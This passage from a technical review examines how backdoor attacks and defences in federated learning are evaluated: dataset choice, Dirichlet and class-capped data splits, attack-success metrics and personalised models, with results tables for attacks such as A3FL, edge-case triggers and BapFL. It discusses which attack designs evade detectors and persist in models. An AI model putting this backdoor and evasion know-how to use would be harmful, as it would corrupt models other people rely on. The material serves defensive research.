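On CIFAR-10, A3FL's ASR is twice that of the edge-case attack, but on FEMNIST the edge-case attack's ASR is more than 30 points higher. Researchers who test on only one of these datasets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which attack is more dangerous, depending on which one they choose.

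Dao and colleagues attribute the weaker results of optimised triggers on FEMNIST to its small grey images, which give the attacker less room to find an effective pattern. This could help explain why A3FL did worse than IBA there, since A3FL adjusts only a 16-pixel patch, whereas IBA's generator can alter the whole image. They also write that the ASR on FEMNIST peaks at about 80% and then falls to 60%, but their results table doesn't show this for either attack. The highest ASR in the table is 61.6% for A3FL and 98.1% for IBA.

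Image size cannot fully explain A3FL's results. When the server used RFA instead of FedAvg, A3FL reached 98.6% attack success on FEMNIST with the same patch size, and the fixed patch's success rate rose from 65.2% to 99.4%. If FedAvg was running at a lower server learning rate, as the CIFAR-10 results also suggested, both backdoors may still have been getting stronger under FedAvg when the attack ended.

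A3FL may also have had an advantage on CIFAR-10, because optimised triggers achieve a high ASR there before any poisoning. Dao and colleagues do not report the corresponding figure for FEMNIST. The amount of data could also matter, because one malicious client optimises the A3FL patch on its own images. An average FEMNIST writer has 227 images across 62 classes, while a CIFAR-10 client has up to 500 from ten classes.

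Dao and colleagues attribute the distributed patch's poor results to random client selection, which rarely brings the fragments together. That explains why the attack did worse than in its original paper, but not why it failed completely on FEMNIST. An average FEMNIST round includes three malicious clients (10% of 30), compared with one on CIFAR-10, so the fragments should appear together more often.

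The distributed patch's attack success rate never exceeded 0.8% on FEMNIST, whichever averaging rule the server used. Its fragments may have been too small to learn, since four equal parts of a 16-pixel patch would have only four pixels each. They may also have matched the background. Publishing a few of the triggered test images would show whether they did.

The edge-case comparison changes both the trigger and the dataset. Dao and colleagues appear to have used the Southwest planes on CIFAR-10 and the Swedish sevens on FEMNIST. A Swedish seven may look more like a one than a plane looks like a truck. The clean-model baseline is probably below 50%, though, because ASR fell below that level after the attack stopped.

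Dao and colleagues also say that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed patches, because ordinary training disturbs the features of rare images less. The FEMNIST results support this, as the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds and the fixed patch lasted 48. The CIFAR-10 lifespans cannot test the claim, because the edge-case attack barely reached the 50% threshold on that dataset.

The choice of dataset affects defences just as strongly. The table shows recall, the share of malicious updates that a detector flags, for the fixed-patch attack. The FEMNIST results cover 100 rounds.

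| Detector | CIFAR-10 recall (%) | FEMNIST recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 93.7 |
| FLAME | 11.5 | 69.4 |
| FLDetector | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| RFLBAT | 36.2 | 23.5 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 42.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 26.3 |

DeepSight has the lowest recall on CIFAR-10 and the highest on FEMNIST. Of the updates it flagged, 6.7% were malicious on CIFAR-10 and 58.1% on FEMNIST. Flagging at random would have done better on CIFAR-10, since about 15% of updates are malicious in rounds that include an attacker.

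Khan and colleagues suggest that malicious updates are harder to spot on FEMNIST because its honest clients differ more from one another. Multi-Krum's results fit that explanation, but DeepSight's and FLAME's contradict it.

None of these differences can be attributed to the images alone, because Dao and colleagues changed several other things at the same time.

| | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
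| Network | ResNet-18 | LeNet |
| Clients | 100 | 3,550 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 30 |
| Malicious clients | 10 | 355 |
| Rounds with no malicious client | 33% | 4% |
| Times each client takes part in 300 rounds | 30 | 2.5 |
| Classes | 10 | 62 |
| Division of data | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | By writer |

The malicious share of updates averages 10% on both FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, but on FEMNIST it varies less from round to round and comes from many more clients. A malicious FEMNIST client with an average amount of data poisons about 71 images per pass, compared with about 156 for a CIFAR-10 client with 500 images.

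Chen and colleagues keep more of the setup constant, using a ResNet-18, 100 clients and 2,000 rounds for both datasets, although the learning rate on FEMNIST is ten times lower. An experimenter could go further by training the same network, with the same number of clients, on CIFAR-10 and the digits-only version of FEMNIST, which both have ten classes. Converting the CIFAR-10 photographs to greyscale would then show how much of the remaining difference is due to colour.

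### What the three datasets leave out

All three datasets consist of small images, each with one correct label. Many federated systems handle text, sensor readings or tables of records, where a patch of pixels has no direct equivalent. The datasets also have few clients compared with a system that runs on phones. FEMNIST has 3,550, while the Reddit data that Caldas and colleagues prepared have 1.66 million.

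Some recent papers cover more datasets. Dao and colleagues test a word-prediction model on Reddit comments from 83,293 users and a sentiment classifier on tweets from 660,120 users. The trigger in both is a phrase inserted into the text. They test only one type of attack on these datasets, so their results cannot show whether the ranking of attacks changes again for text. Their software also supports MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, but the paper reports no attack results for either.

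Chen and colleagues omit MNIST and add two text datasets (IMDB film reviews and AG News articles) and two tabular datasets (Purchase100, which lists shoppers' purchases, and Texas100, which describes hospital stays). Under conditions they consider practical, several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and the text datasets, but results on the tabular datasets were much less consistent. On Texas100, the edge-case attack stayed effective, while the distributed trigger, Neurotoxin and scaled updates did much worse. At one setting on Purchase100, the distributed trigger reached a high ASR, but clean accuracy collapsed.

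These results are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not specify the triggers, the target labels or the share of each malicious client's data that is poisoned. In a table of yes-or-no entries, a trigger might change one entry or fifty, and an edge case could be almost any unusual record. ASR varied greatly between kinds of data in these experiments, but the variation may come partly from how the attacks were adapted to each kind.

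Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers neither medical data nor time series, such as sensor readings. Texas100 provides some medical data, but it contains no scans and does not follow patients over time. A backdoor in a time series might depend on a sequence of readings rather than a single one, so the experimenter would have to decide where to insert the trigger and how much of the series to count as one test input.

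## How the split of data among clients changes the results

MNIST and CIFAR-10 come as single collections, so experimenters must decide which images each simulated client holds. Published results differ on how this choice affects backdoors. *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reports that ASR fell as clients' data became less alike, while *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it rose by almost 5 points. The two studies used different splitting methods, triggers and numbers of malicious clients, any of which could explain the difference.

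### Ways of dividing a dataset

To make an IID (independent and identically distributed) split, the experimenter shuffles the images and divides them among the clients, so each client has roughly the same class mix as the whole dataset. Khan and colleagues found that about half of the 50 defence papers they reviewed used IID data, despite evidence that attacks on such data are easier to stop.

The simplest way to make clients differ is to cap the number of classes each one holds. *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) cuts the training data into single-class pieces and gives each client a fixed number of pieces from different classes. With 100 clients and two classes each, CIFAR-10 would yield 200 pieces of 250 images, and each client would have 500 images from only two of the ten classes.

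Another method assigns each group of clients a class. As *FedGrad* describes it for CIFAR-10, the experimenter randomly divides the clients into ten groups, one per class, gives each group a fraction φ of the images in its class, and distributes the rest among the other clients. At φ = 0.5, about half of a client's images belong to one class and the rest cover the other nine. Clients in the same group have nearly identical class mixes, so Khan and colleagues call this kind of split locally IID but globally non-IID.

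The most common way to split the data in recent work uses a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 100%. Some experimenters draw each client's mix of the ten classes, for example 60% cats, 25% ships and a little of everything else, and then pick images to match, up to a number they set for each client. Others draw the share of each class that goes to each client. A client's total is then the sum of ten random amounts, so some clients end up with far more images than others.

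When CIFAR-10 is split among 100 clients, both procedures give each client 500 images on average and produce similar class mixes. But if the experimenter divides the dataset class by class, the standard deviation of a client's total is about 165 images at α = 0.9, 220 at α = 0.5 and 470 at α = 0.1. If the server weights updates by dataset size, a malicious client that happens to receive 1,000 images has twice the average influence. Equal weights remove that advantage, but the client still takes more training steps in each pass over its data.

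Khan and colleagues consider Dirichlet splits more realistic than class groups, partly because real clients, like those in a Dirichlet split, hold different amounts of data. At α = 0.5, the standard deviation of the amount of data per client is 44% of the average, close to the 39% for FEMNIST's writers. At α = 0.1, it is 95%.

FEMNIST comes already divided by writer, so its split also captures differences in handwriting, which the artificial methods do not imitate. However, this split has no parameter for an experimenter to vary.

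| Method | Most even setting | Most uneven setting | Dataset sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on classes | Every class allowed | One class per client | Usually equal |
| Groups tied to a class | φ = 0.1 for ten classes | φ = 1 | Nearly equal |
| Dirichlet, class shares drawn for each client | Very large α | α near 0 | Chosen by the experimenter |
| Dirichlet, client shares drawn for each class | Very large α | α near 0 | Unequal |
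| By writer | No setting | No setting | As in the original data |

*FedGrad* describes φ = 0 as the IID setting. But if the remaining images of each class go only to other groups, a client at φ = 0 has no images of its own group's class, and the split is even at φ = 0.1.

### What a value of α means

The effective number of classes in a client's data makes α easier to interpret. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the shares of the ten classes in that data, the effective number is 1/(p₁² + … + p₁₀²). This is the number of equally common classes that would give the same sum of squares. It is 1 if the client has a single class and 10 if all ten are equally common.

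If the shares come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, each squared share has an expected value of (α + 1) / [10(10α + 1)]. Adding the ten gives

E[Σ pᵢ²] = (α + 1) / (10α + 1)

The table shows the inverse of this value and the expected number of classes that are absent when the client draws 500 images.

| α | Effective number of classes | Classes absent from 500 images |
|---|---|---|
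| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.0 |

Backdoor papers that use an α of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 all describe their data as non-IID. At 0.2, a client typically has no images of three classes, while at 0.9 most clients have at least a few images of every class. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of with a server, calls 0.5 a standard choice.

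The same α also gives clients a different effective number of classes when the datasets have different numbers of classes. With N classes in the dataset, a typical client has effectively (Nα + 1) / (α + 1) of them. Wang and colleagues tested a trigger-optimising attack with α = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and α = 0.01 for Tiny-ImageNet, so a typical client had effectively four of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and three of the 200 in Tiny-ImageNet.

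Confusing the two splitting methods causes larger errors. A client has effectively 1.2 classes in a class-tied group at φ = 0.9, but 5.3 under a Dirichlet split at α = 0.9. *FedBAP* sets a "concentration parameter", a term for Dirichlet distributions, to 0.9, but cites a paper that used class-tied groups. It also treats a value of 1.0 as IID, which is wrong for both methods. At 1.0, a client has only 5.5 effective classes under a Dirichlet split and one in a class-tied group.

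*FedBAP* reports that the accuracy of most defences fell as the parameter decreased. This fits a Dirichlet split. If the parameter were φ instead, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 would have made the data more even and should have raised accuracy. If the split was Dirichlet and the code did not treat 1.0 as a special case, the "IID" results came from data almost as uneven as the default.

### Early evidence that uneven data weaken backdoors

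Zawad and colleagues used a cap on classes and measured unevenness with a heterogeneity index:

HI(c) = 1 − (c − 1) / (C − 1)

Here c is the maximum number of classes a client may hold and C is the total number in the dataset. The index is 0 if clients may hold every class and 1 if each holds only one. The experiments used FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Sent140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative.

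| | FEMNIST | Sent140 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 179 | 50 | 200 |
| Clients per round | 17 | 10 | 20 |
| Rounds | 2,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Training examples | 49,644 | 6,553 | 50,000 |
| Test examples | 4,964 | 655 | 10,000 |

Zawad and colleagues used the distributed trigger attack. Half of the clients in each round were malicious, and each poisoned half of its data, so about a quarter of all the examples in a round carried a trigger, compared with about 3% in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Dao and colleagues. To measure attack success, Zawad and colleagues stamped the trigger on half of the test set and excluded examples that already belonged to the target class. For Sent140, that leaves only about 160 tweets, so the attack success rate has a margin of error of up to 8 points.

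They ran the experiment ten times at each index value, giving the malicious clients a different class mix each time. As the index rose, the median attack success rate fell and the results of the ten runs varied more. Their explanation is that a client with few classes overfits to them, and the exaggerated features of those classes outweigh the trigger. They found the same pattern when they replaced the class cap with Gaussian sampling. They write that Dirichlet splits also gave consistent results, but their appendix shows only the Gaussian ones.

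The index is coarse when a dataset has few classes. Sent140 has two classes, so the index can only be 0 or 1, and the experiment can compare two splits but cannot show a trend. With ten classes, the index moves in steps of one ninth. Zawad and colleagues give a value of 0.5 for one CIFAR-10 experiment, which lies between the values for five classes (0.56) and six (0.44).

Next, they kept the honest clients' data fixed and tried 25 different class mixes for the malicious clients. ASR differed considerably between mixes on all three datasets. When they also varied the number of malicious clients and the amount of poisoned data, they found no clear pattern, and two other attacks gave the same result. They concluded that the data malicious clients hold matter more than the number of malicious clients.

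To measure how far a malicious dataset is from the overall one, they used the chi-squared distance

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

where Oᵢ is the frequency of class i in the malicious data and Eᵢ its frequency in all the training data. ASR tended to be higher when the distance was small, and a small distance could make up for having less poisoned data. In one test, they supplied attackers with a false description of the overall class mix. The malicious data ended up at a distance of about 0.8, and ASR averaged 46% instead of 80%.

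Zawad and colleagues do not recommend relying on uneven data for protection. When malicious clients changed only the point in local training at which they used poisoned examples, the attack success rate rose at every level of unevenness, with the largest increases on the most uneven splits. Most of the apparent protection therefore depended on the attacker keeping to the default schedule.

### Later results that disagree

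Hao and colleagues compared an IID split of CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5. They trained a ResNet-18 with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and began poisoning at round 200. Their attack plants ten backdoors at once, one for each target class, using optimised triggers that cover the whole image. Average ASR rose from 88.83% under the IID split to 93.69% under the Dirichlet split, while clean accuracy fell from 89.87% to 86.70%. ASR rose for nine of the ten target classes, by up to 13.0 points for cars, and fell by 1.9 points for aeroplanes.

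Wang and colleagues reached an ASR of 95.71% on non-IID CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 and 90.87% on Tiny-ImageNet at α = 0.01. Backdoors can therefore succeed on very uneven data, but these results don't establish that the unevenness helped, because the IID results appear only as curves, which also reach high values.

Several recent papers vary α and find little change in ASR. *Bypassing Krum* (2026), which tests an attack against the Krum defence on CIFAR-10, reports an ASR of 99.94% at α = 0.7, 98.02% at 0.5 and 98.20% at 0.3. *HPE* (2026) reports that its attack was stable at α = 0.1 and α = 10, which span almost the full range from one class per client to an even mix. In that experiment the clients used self-supervised learning, which trains on unlabelled images, so an uneven class mix may matter less.

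Other papers report that ASR increases as clients' data become more different. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) tested a defence on CIFAR-10 and found that a higher α improved clean accuracy and lowered ASR, with little further improvement between α = 1 and α = 5. *FedGraph* (2026) studied the fine-tuning of language models and concluded that uneven data substantially strengthen backdoors, citing an average ASR of 61.82% at α = 0.1. It adds that ASR remained high with an IID split, so uneven data were not the main reason the attacks worked.

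A very high or very low ASR leaves little room for the split to have any effect. The ASR in *Bypassing Krum* was already 98% to 100%, so it could hardly have risen. In *FedGrad*, the ASR of an edge-case attack against the paper's own defence stayed near 5% at every level of φ. If the test used the usual 196 edge-case images, 5% is about ten of them, too few to reveal a change of one or two percentage points.

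### Which images the attacker holds

An uneven split changes the malicious clients' data as well as everyone else's. Mei and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of these two changes. They used 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ran each setting ten times with a different target class each time. The ASR of two existing attacks dropped as the heterogeneity index rose, which agrees with Zawad and colleagues' results.

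They then gave the malicious clients synthetic images of the classes they lacked and left the honest clients' data unchanged. ASR became stable across the whole range of splits and rose by 20% to 60% at the uneven end. Much of the earlier drop therefore came from gaps in the attacker's data. Mei and colleagues suggest that a trigger works only on classes the attacker used in poisoned training. If so, a lone malicious client with images from half of the classes could reach an ASR of only about 50%, however well the backdoor worked on those classes.

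Reporting ASR separately for each source class would test this. The backdoor should work on the classes the attacker held and fail on the others. If it were equally weak on all classes, it would be more plausible that honest clients' overfitting suppresses the trigger.

The number of malicious clients matters too. For a dataset with ten equal classes, the expected chi-squared distance between one Dirichlet client and the whole dataset, measured on class shares, is 9 / (10α + 1), which is 4.5 at α = 0.1, 1.5 at α = 0.5 and 0.9 at α = 0.9. If M malicious clients have equal amounts of independently drawn data, the distance for their combined data is M times smaller. At α = 0.5 it is 0.15 for ten clients and would be 0.05 for the 30 in the experiment of Hao and colleagues, so their attacker had almost balanced data overall, even though each client's share was uneven.

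This also complicates the claim that the attacker's data matter more than the number of malicious clients. Adding malicious clients brings their combined data closer to the overall mix, unless the experimenter deliberately assigns the data they hold. On Tiny-ImageNet at α = 0.01, Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor became more effective as the share of malicious clients rose from 5% to 25%. More poisoned updates and better coverage of the classes could both have contributed.

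A malicious client may also have many images that already belong to the target class. Adding the trigger to those images does not change their labels, so they cannot train the model to misclassify images from other classes. At α = 0.1, the target class's share of a client's data averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Two clients that each poison 20 images per batch may therefore train on very different numbers of mislabelled images, unless the code selects only images from other classes.

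### Clean accuracy and the type of trigger

Uneven splits usually lower clean accuracy, and a less accurate model misclassifies more images as the target class. That effect is too small to explain the result of Hao and colleagues, in which ASR rose by 4.86 points. Their model's error rate rose by 3.17 points, which would add only about 0.35 points to the target class if the extra errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

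The type of trigger is a more likely explanation. Hao and colleagues also applied their optimised triggers to an unpoisoned model trained on IID data and obtained an average ASR of 77.39%. Poisoning added only 11.44 points. They did not report the same test for an unpoisoned model trained on the uneven split. If that model's ASR were about 82%, the whole increase of 4.86 points would be due to the model being easier to fool, not to a stronger backdoor.

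For a fixed patch, the baseline is low, so nearly all of the ASR depends on what the model learns from poisoned images. A model that learns slowly from uneven data may also learn the trigger slowly. Zawad and colleagues plot ASR against the heterogeneity index but not clean accuracy, so their results don't show whether only the backdoor weakened or the model learned everything less well. This uncertainty matters most for Sent140, where they trained for only ten rounds.

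Fixed and optimised triggers may have given different results because the studies split the data differently. The studies that found a clear fall in ASR with fixed triggers also capped the number of classes per client, so clients had no images of some classes. Hao and colleagues used a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5, where a client with 500 images lacks about one class on average. None of these papers tested both kinds of trigger on both kinds of split, which would take four sets of runs.

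### Honest clients that look suspicious

The split can also affect ASR when a defence is in place, because many defences look for updates that differ from the rest, and honest updates differ more when clients hold different data. Zawad and colleagues compared each client's final-layer weights with those of the previous global model. As the heterogeneity index rose, honest clients' weights became less similar to the global model's, and their range of similarity could overlap with that of malicious clients.

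Results from several defences fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that Krum was more effective against their attack when the data were IID. *FedGraph*'s defence caught 91.75% of malicious clients with an IID split and 85.25% at α = 0.1, while the share of honest clients it wrongly flagged rose from 3% to 5%. In the *FedBAP* experiments, most of the older defences allowed a higher ASR as α fell.

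A defence can keep ASR low while rejecting many honest updates. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tested its defence at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. ASR stayed between 1.74% and 2.21% and clean accuracy stayed near 96%, but the server rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates. Most of these updates came from a few clients with unusual data, and the server rejected 82% to 93% of the updates from the five worst affected. A table with only ASR and average accuracy would not show this effect of the data split.

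Khan and colleagues show that an attack's effect depends on the method used to split the data as well as on how uneven the split is. They ran an untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST while the server used a trimmed mean. With class-tied groups, the attack lowered accuracy by 5 points at the most even setting and 9 points at φ = 0.9. With a Dirichlet split, it lowered accuracy by 8 points at α = 0.5 and 27 points at α = 0.1.

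The class-tied split at φ = 0.9 is more uneven than the Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 (an effective number of classes of 1.2 against 1.8), yet the attack did only a third as much damage under the class-tied split. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to how honest updates scatter. Clients in a class-tied group resemble one another, while each Dirichlet client has its own mix of classes. Their attack was not a backdoor, so the size of the effect may not carry over to backdoors, but two splits with the same effective number of classes may still not be equally hard to defend.

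### Too few runs

Published results differ on whether uneven data raise or lower ASR, but they more consistently show that uneven data make it less predictable. In tests without a defence, Zawad and colleagues found that ASR varied more when the data were uneven. In the *Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* experiments, the standard deviation of ASR was 17.32 points at α = 0.1 and between 2.87 and 7.78 points for α of 0.4 or more.

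If those figures describe variation between runs, an experimenter can use them to estimate how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose ASR has a standard deviation of 17.3 points with a very uneven split and 5 points with an even one. To reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference between them to 4.86 points, the gain Hao and colleagues reported, the experimenter would need about 53 runs with each split. If the standard deviation were 7.78 points for both splits, 20 runs with each would be enough.

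Hao and colleagues report results for ten target classes, but these are not independent runs because all ten triggers go into the same model. An unusually favourable split or training run would therefore affect all ten results. The consistency across classes shows that no single target produced the average, but a second Dirichlet split at the same α might not give a similar gain.

The split is random, so two experimenters who both use α = 0.1 may give their malicious clients completely different classes. An experimenter who draws one split and repeats the training five times will miss that variation and report a standard deviation that is too small.

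### Isolating the effect of the split

A sound comparison would vary the honest and malicious clients' data separately. In one set of runs, the malicious clients would keep the same balanced data while the honest clients' split ranged from IID to α = 0.1. In a second set, the honest clients would keep an IID split while the malicious clients' data became more uneven. In a third, both would vary together, as they would in practice. Comparing the three would show whether an uneven split affects the results mainly by leaving gaps in the attacker's data or by changing honest training.

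The experimenter should also fix the number of clients, the rounds in which malicious clients take part, the trigger procedure, the target class, the weight of each update and the number of mislabelled images used to compute it. If the splits produce different dataset sizes, a run with equal sizes would show how much of the effect comes from size alone.

Any choice of training length can affect a comparison between even and uneven splits. After the same number of rounds, a model trained on data split unevenly among clients is usually less accurate than one trained on an even split. Training it for longer can close the gap, but also gives the attacker more rounds unless the attack starts only when all the models have reached the same accuracy. Reporting results at both equal rounds and equal accuracy would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

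Besides α, a paper should state whether it drew shares for each client or for each class, and give the measured effective number of classes and the range of dataset sizes. It should report ASR with a clean-model baseline from the same split, clean accuracy, and results by source class. For each setting, it should draw several independent splits and test every attack and defence on all of them. *BackDFL* follows part of this advice by reporting each combination of attack and defence on both IID and non-IID data.

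With FEMNIST, an experimenter can shuffle the images among the writers while keeping each writer's number of images the same. Comparing ASR on the shuffled and original versions would show how much handwriting and class mix affect it.

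## Measuring backdoors when each client has its own model

When clients hold very different data, a single global model may perform badly for some of them. Personalised federated learning lets clients learn from one another but gives each its own model, fitted to its own data. This produces one ASR per client, so the experimenter has to decide which clients to count and how to average their ASRs. Published average ASRs for one personalisation method, FedRep, range from below 10% to 100%.

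### Full and partial sharing

With full sharing, clients exchange a whole model and use it as a guide for training their own. Let θ_g stand for the shared model, θᵢ for client i's own model and Lᵢ for the loss on client i's data. The clients' models should minimise

Σᵢ [Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ · d(θᵢ, θ_g)]

where d measures the distance between the two models' weights. At λ = 0, each client trains alone and learns nothing from the others. A very large λ forces every client's model to match the shared one.

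Ditto follows this formula closely. A selected client trains the shared model on its data and returns it, then separately trains its own model with the penalty λ · d. pFedMe uses a similar penalty, but the client trains its own model first and uses the result to update the shared one. Fine-tuning uses no penalty. The clients train an ordinary global model together, then each trains its copy a little longer on its own data.

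With partial sharing, each client keeps some layers to itself. If s stands for the shared weights and pᵢ for client i's private ones, the aim is to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ(s, pᵢ)

In FedRep, each client keeps its final layer private, which turns features into labels, and shares the earlier layers that extract those features. In FedBN, each client keeps its batch-normalisation layers private, which rescale the signals passing through the network.

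A backdoor therefore reaches an honest client differently under each method. In Ditto, it can enter the client's model only through the penalty that ties that model to the shared one. With fine-tuning, it has to remain after the extra local training. In FedRep, it arrives with the shared layers but works only if the client's own final layer maps the features produced by the trigger to the target label.

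### One attack success rate per client

For client i, the ASR formula becomes

ASRᵢ = (number of images x in D′ᵢ with fᵢ(x ⊕ τ) = t) / (number of images in D′ᵢ)

where fᵢ is the client's own model and D′ᵢ contains its test images from outside the target class. If all of a client's test images belong to the target class, D′ᵢ is empty and the client has no ASR.

Most papers leave malicious clients out of the average ASR because including them can inflate it. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and their own models have an ASR of 100%, while the honest clients' models have an ASR of 10%. The average over all 100 clients is 19%, almost twice the rate for honest clients.

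The average also depends on whether larger clients get more weight. Suppose three honest clients have 1,000, 100 and 100 triggered test images, with ASRs of 20%, 90% and 90%. The plain mean is (20 + 90 + 90) / 3 = 66.7%. Weighting by the number of images gives (200 + 90 + 90) / 1,200 = 31.7%. The plain mean describes a typical client, while the weighted mean describes a typical triggered image if attackers spread the trigger in proportion to clients' data. Neither mean shows that the backdoor works on two of the three clients.

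An experimenter can test each model on its own client's images or test all of them on one common set. Using each client's own images is more realistic, but the results then reflect differences between the test sets as well as between the models. If the backdoor works better on cats than on ships, clients with many cat images will appear more vulnerable. A common set removes that problem, though it includes classes that some clients never encounter.

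High clean accuracy is easier to achieve on a client's own images because they cover fewer classes. With a Dirichlet split of ten classes, a model that always predicts its client's most common class would score at least 25% on average at α = 0.5 and at least 55% at α = 0.1. The same model would score 10% on a balanced test set. The clean accuracy of personalised models is therefore not comparable with that of a global model tested on a balanced set.

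A client updates its private layers only when the server selects it. If the server selects 10% of clients per round, private layers are on average about nine rounds older than the shared ones. This mismatch may lower both clean accuracy and ASR. Letting every client retrain its private layers before the test removes the mismatch, but the retraining may change the ASR.

### Clients without the target class

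A client that has no images of the target class may have a low ASR for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose the target is "aeroplane" and the client has no aeroplane images. In FedRep, the client trains its final layer only on its own images, so every training example lowers the score for "aeroplane". The model may then almost never predict "aeroplane", with or without a trigger.

The experimenter can check for this by testing the client's model on ordinary images of aeroplanes. If the model fails to recognise them, its low ASR shows only that it cannot identify the target class. A model that recognises aeroplanes but is unaffected by the trigger has resisted the backdoor.

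When 100 clients share CIFAR-10 under a Dirichlet split, about half of them have no examples of a given class at α = 0.1, and about 9% have none at α = 0.5. If the ASR of all those clients were zero, the plain mean could not exceed about 50% at α = 0.1 or 91% at α = 0.5.

Counting target-class images as successes causes the opposite error and distorts individual clients' results more than the average. A client whose test images are 60% aeroplanes would have an ASR near 60% before any attack, while a client with no aeroplanes would have one near zero.

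### The case for partial sharing

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, ran 600 experiments with four attacks on six personalisation methods. They used CIFAR-10, divided among 100 clients, and a 200-client version of FEMNIST. The triggers were a 3-by-3-pixel patch, a blended Hello Kitty picture, a faint wave pattern and edge-case images. One malicious client took part every tenth round and could change only its training data. In all but the edge-case attack, it added the trigger to half of its images.

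They measured clean accuracy on every client's test images but excluded the malicious client when measuring ASR. For the edge-case attack, they instead used a shared set of images, 196 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for FEMNIST. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

The two partial-sharing methods did best. Under FedRep, the blended trigger's ASR stayed below 20% and the other three triggers' stayed below 10%. FedBN kept all four below 20% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Neither method lost clean accuracy. Norm clipping, added noise and Krum reduced the blended trigger's ASR only with a serious loss of accuracy.

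An ASR just below 10% may mean that there was no backdoor. Qin and colleagues define ASR as the share of poisoned samples that receive the target label, without excluding images that already belong to the target class. If their code counted these images, an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model with 78% accuracy would have an ASR of about 10%.

Full sharing gave little protection. In Ditto, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered ASR slightly but slowed training considerably. Fine-tuning the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks for 50 passes over each client's data left ASR unchanged. pFedMe seemed more robust, but its ASR rose by 15% when clients made six passes per round instead of three.

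### Why private layers help

To find out where FedRep stopped the backdoor, Qin and colleagues plotted the features that the shared layers extracted from images held by the malicious client and four honest ones. Most triggered images formed a single cluster, so the shared layers had learned to recognise the trigger. But the honest clients' final layers had not learned to connect that cluster with the target label.

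In *Bad-PFL*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the shared layers carry the backdoor, which gives more direct evidence than a plot of a few clients. They took FedRep and FedBN models from attacked systems, froze the shared layers and trained only the private ones on triggered and clean images for 15 steps. ASR rose to nearly 100%, compared with only about 10% when they trained models from an unattacked system in the same way. The brief training could not have created the backdoor by itself, so the shared layers must already have contained most of it.

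FedBN's protection appears to depend on differences between clients. Qin and colleagues suggest that an honest client's normalisation layers rescale the trigger's signal differently from the attacker's, so the signal no longer activates the backdoor. When they gave all clients the same class mix, these layers became more alike and ASR rose. With a ResNet-18, FedBN gave no protection in this setting. Tests of FedBN on IID and non-IID data can therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

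These results led them to propose a defence called Simple-Tuning. After ordinary training, each client resets its model's final layer to random weights and retrains only that layer on its own data. The table shows their results for FedAvg on CIFAR-10.

| Network and trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | ASR after retraining without the random restart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, patch | 89.2 | 39.3 | 90.1 |
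| ResNet-18, blended | 97.5 | 47.2 | 97.4 |
| Smaller network, patch | 76.5 | 6.4 | 71.0 |
| Smaller network, blended | 76.7 | 13.8 | 77.1 |

The last column shows that the random restart is essential. Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points, probably because the new final layers fitted each client's class mix. However, the ASR on the ResNet-18 was 39% to 47%, which is far from safe and higher than with FedRep.

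Fan and colleagues found that full sharing offers some protection too. Two existing attacks reached an ASR of about 90% on the global model but typically 60% to 80% on clients' own models under Ditto, pFedMe and the similar method FedProx. When they removed the penalty that ties the models together, the clients' ASR dropped to 10%, which confirms that the penalty transfers the backdoor from the global model to the clients' models. An attack that works on 60% to 80% of triggered images is still largely successful, although Fan and colleagues describe existing attacks as failing against personalised systems.

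### Attackers who control local training

Ye and colleagues tested whether partial sharing still helps against an attacker who controls how a malicious client trains as well as its data. Their attack, BapFL, uses that control to make the backdoor work with final layers other than the attacker's own. They used FedPer, which keeps the final layers private, as FedRep does, but trains all the layers together.

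Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of this extra control by comparing BapFL with simple data poisoning. With the same number of malicious clients, BapFL reached an ASR of 94.21% on MNIST, while poisoned data alone reached only 14.36%. The low second figure supports Qin and colleagues' finding for FedRep. Ye and colleagues' tests contradicted the finding for FedBN, which gave negligible protection even against simple data poisoning.

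Simple-Tuning also did poorly against BapFL, the stronger attack. In a test on MNIST, it reduced the ASR of ordinary data poisoning to 5.05% but BapFL's only to 88.65%.

BapFL became much less effective as the clients' data became more uneven.

| Dirichlet α | MNIST ASR (%) | Fashion-MNIST ASR (%) | CIFAR-10 ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.82 | 35.58 | 18.25 |
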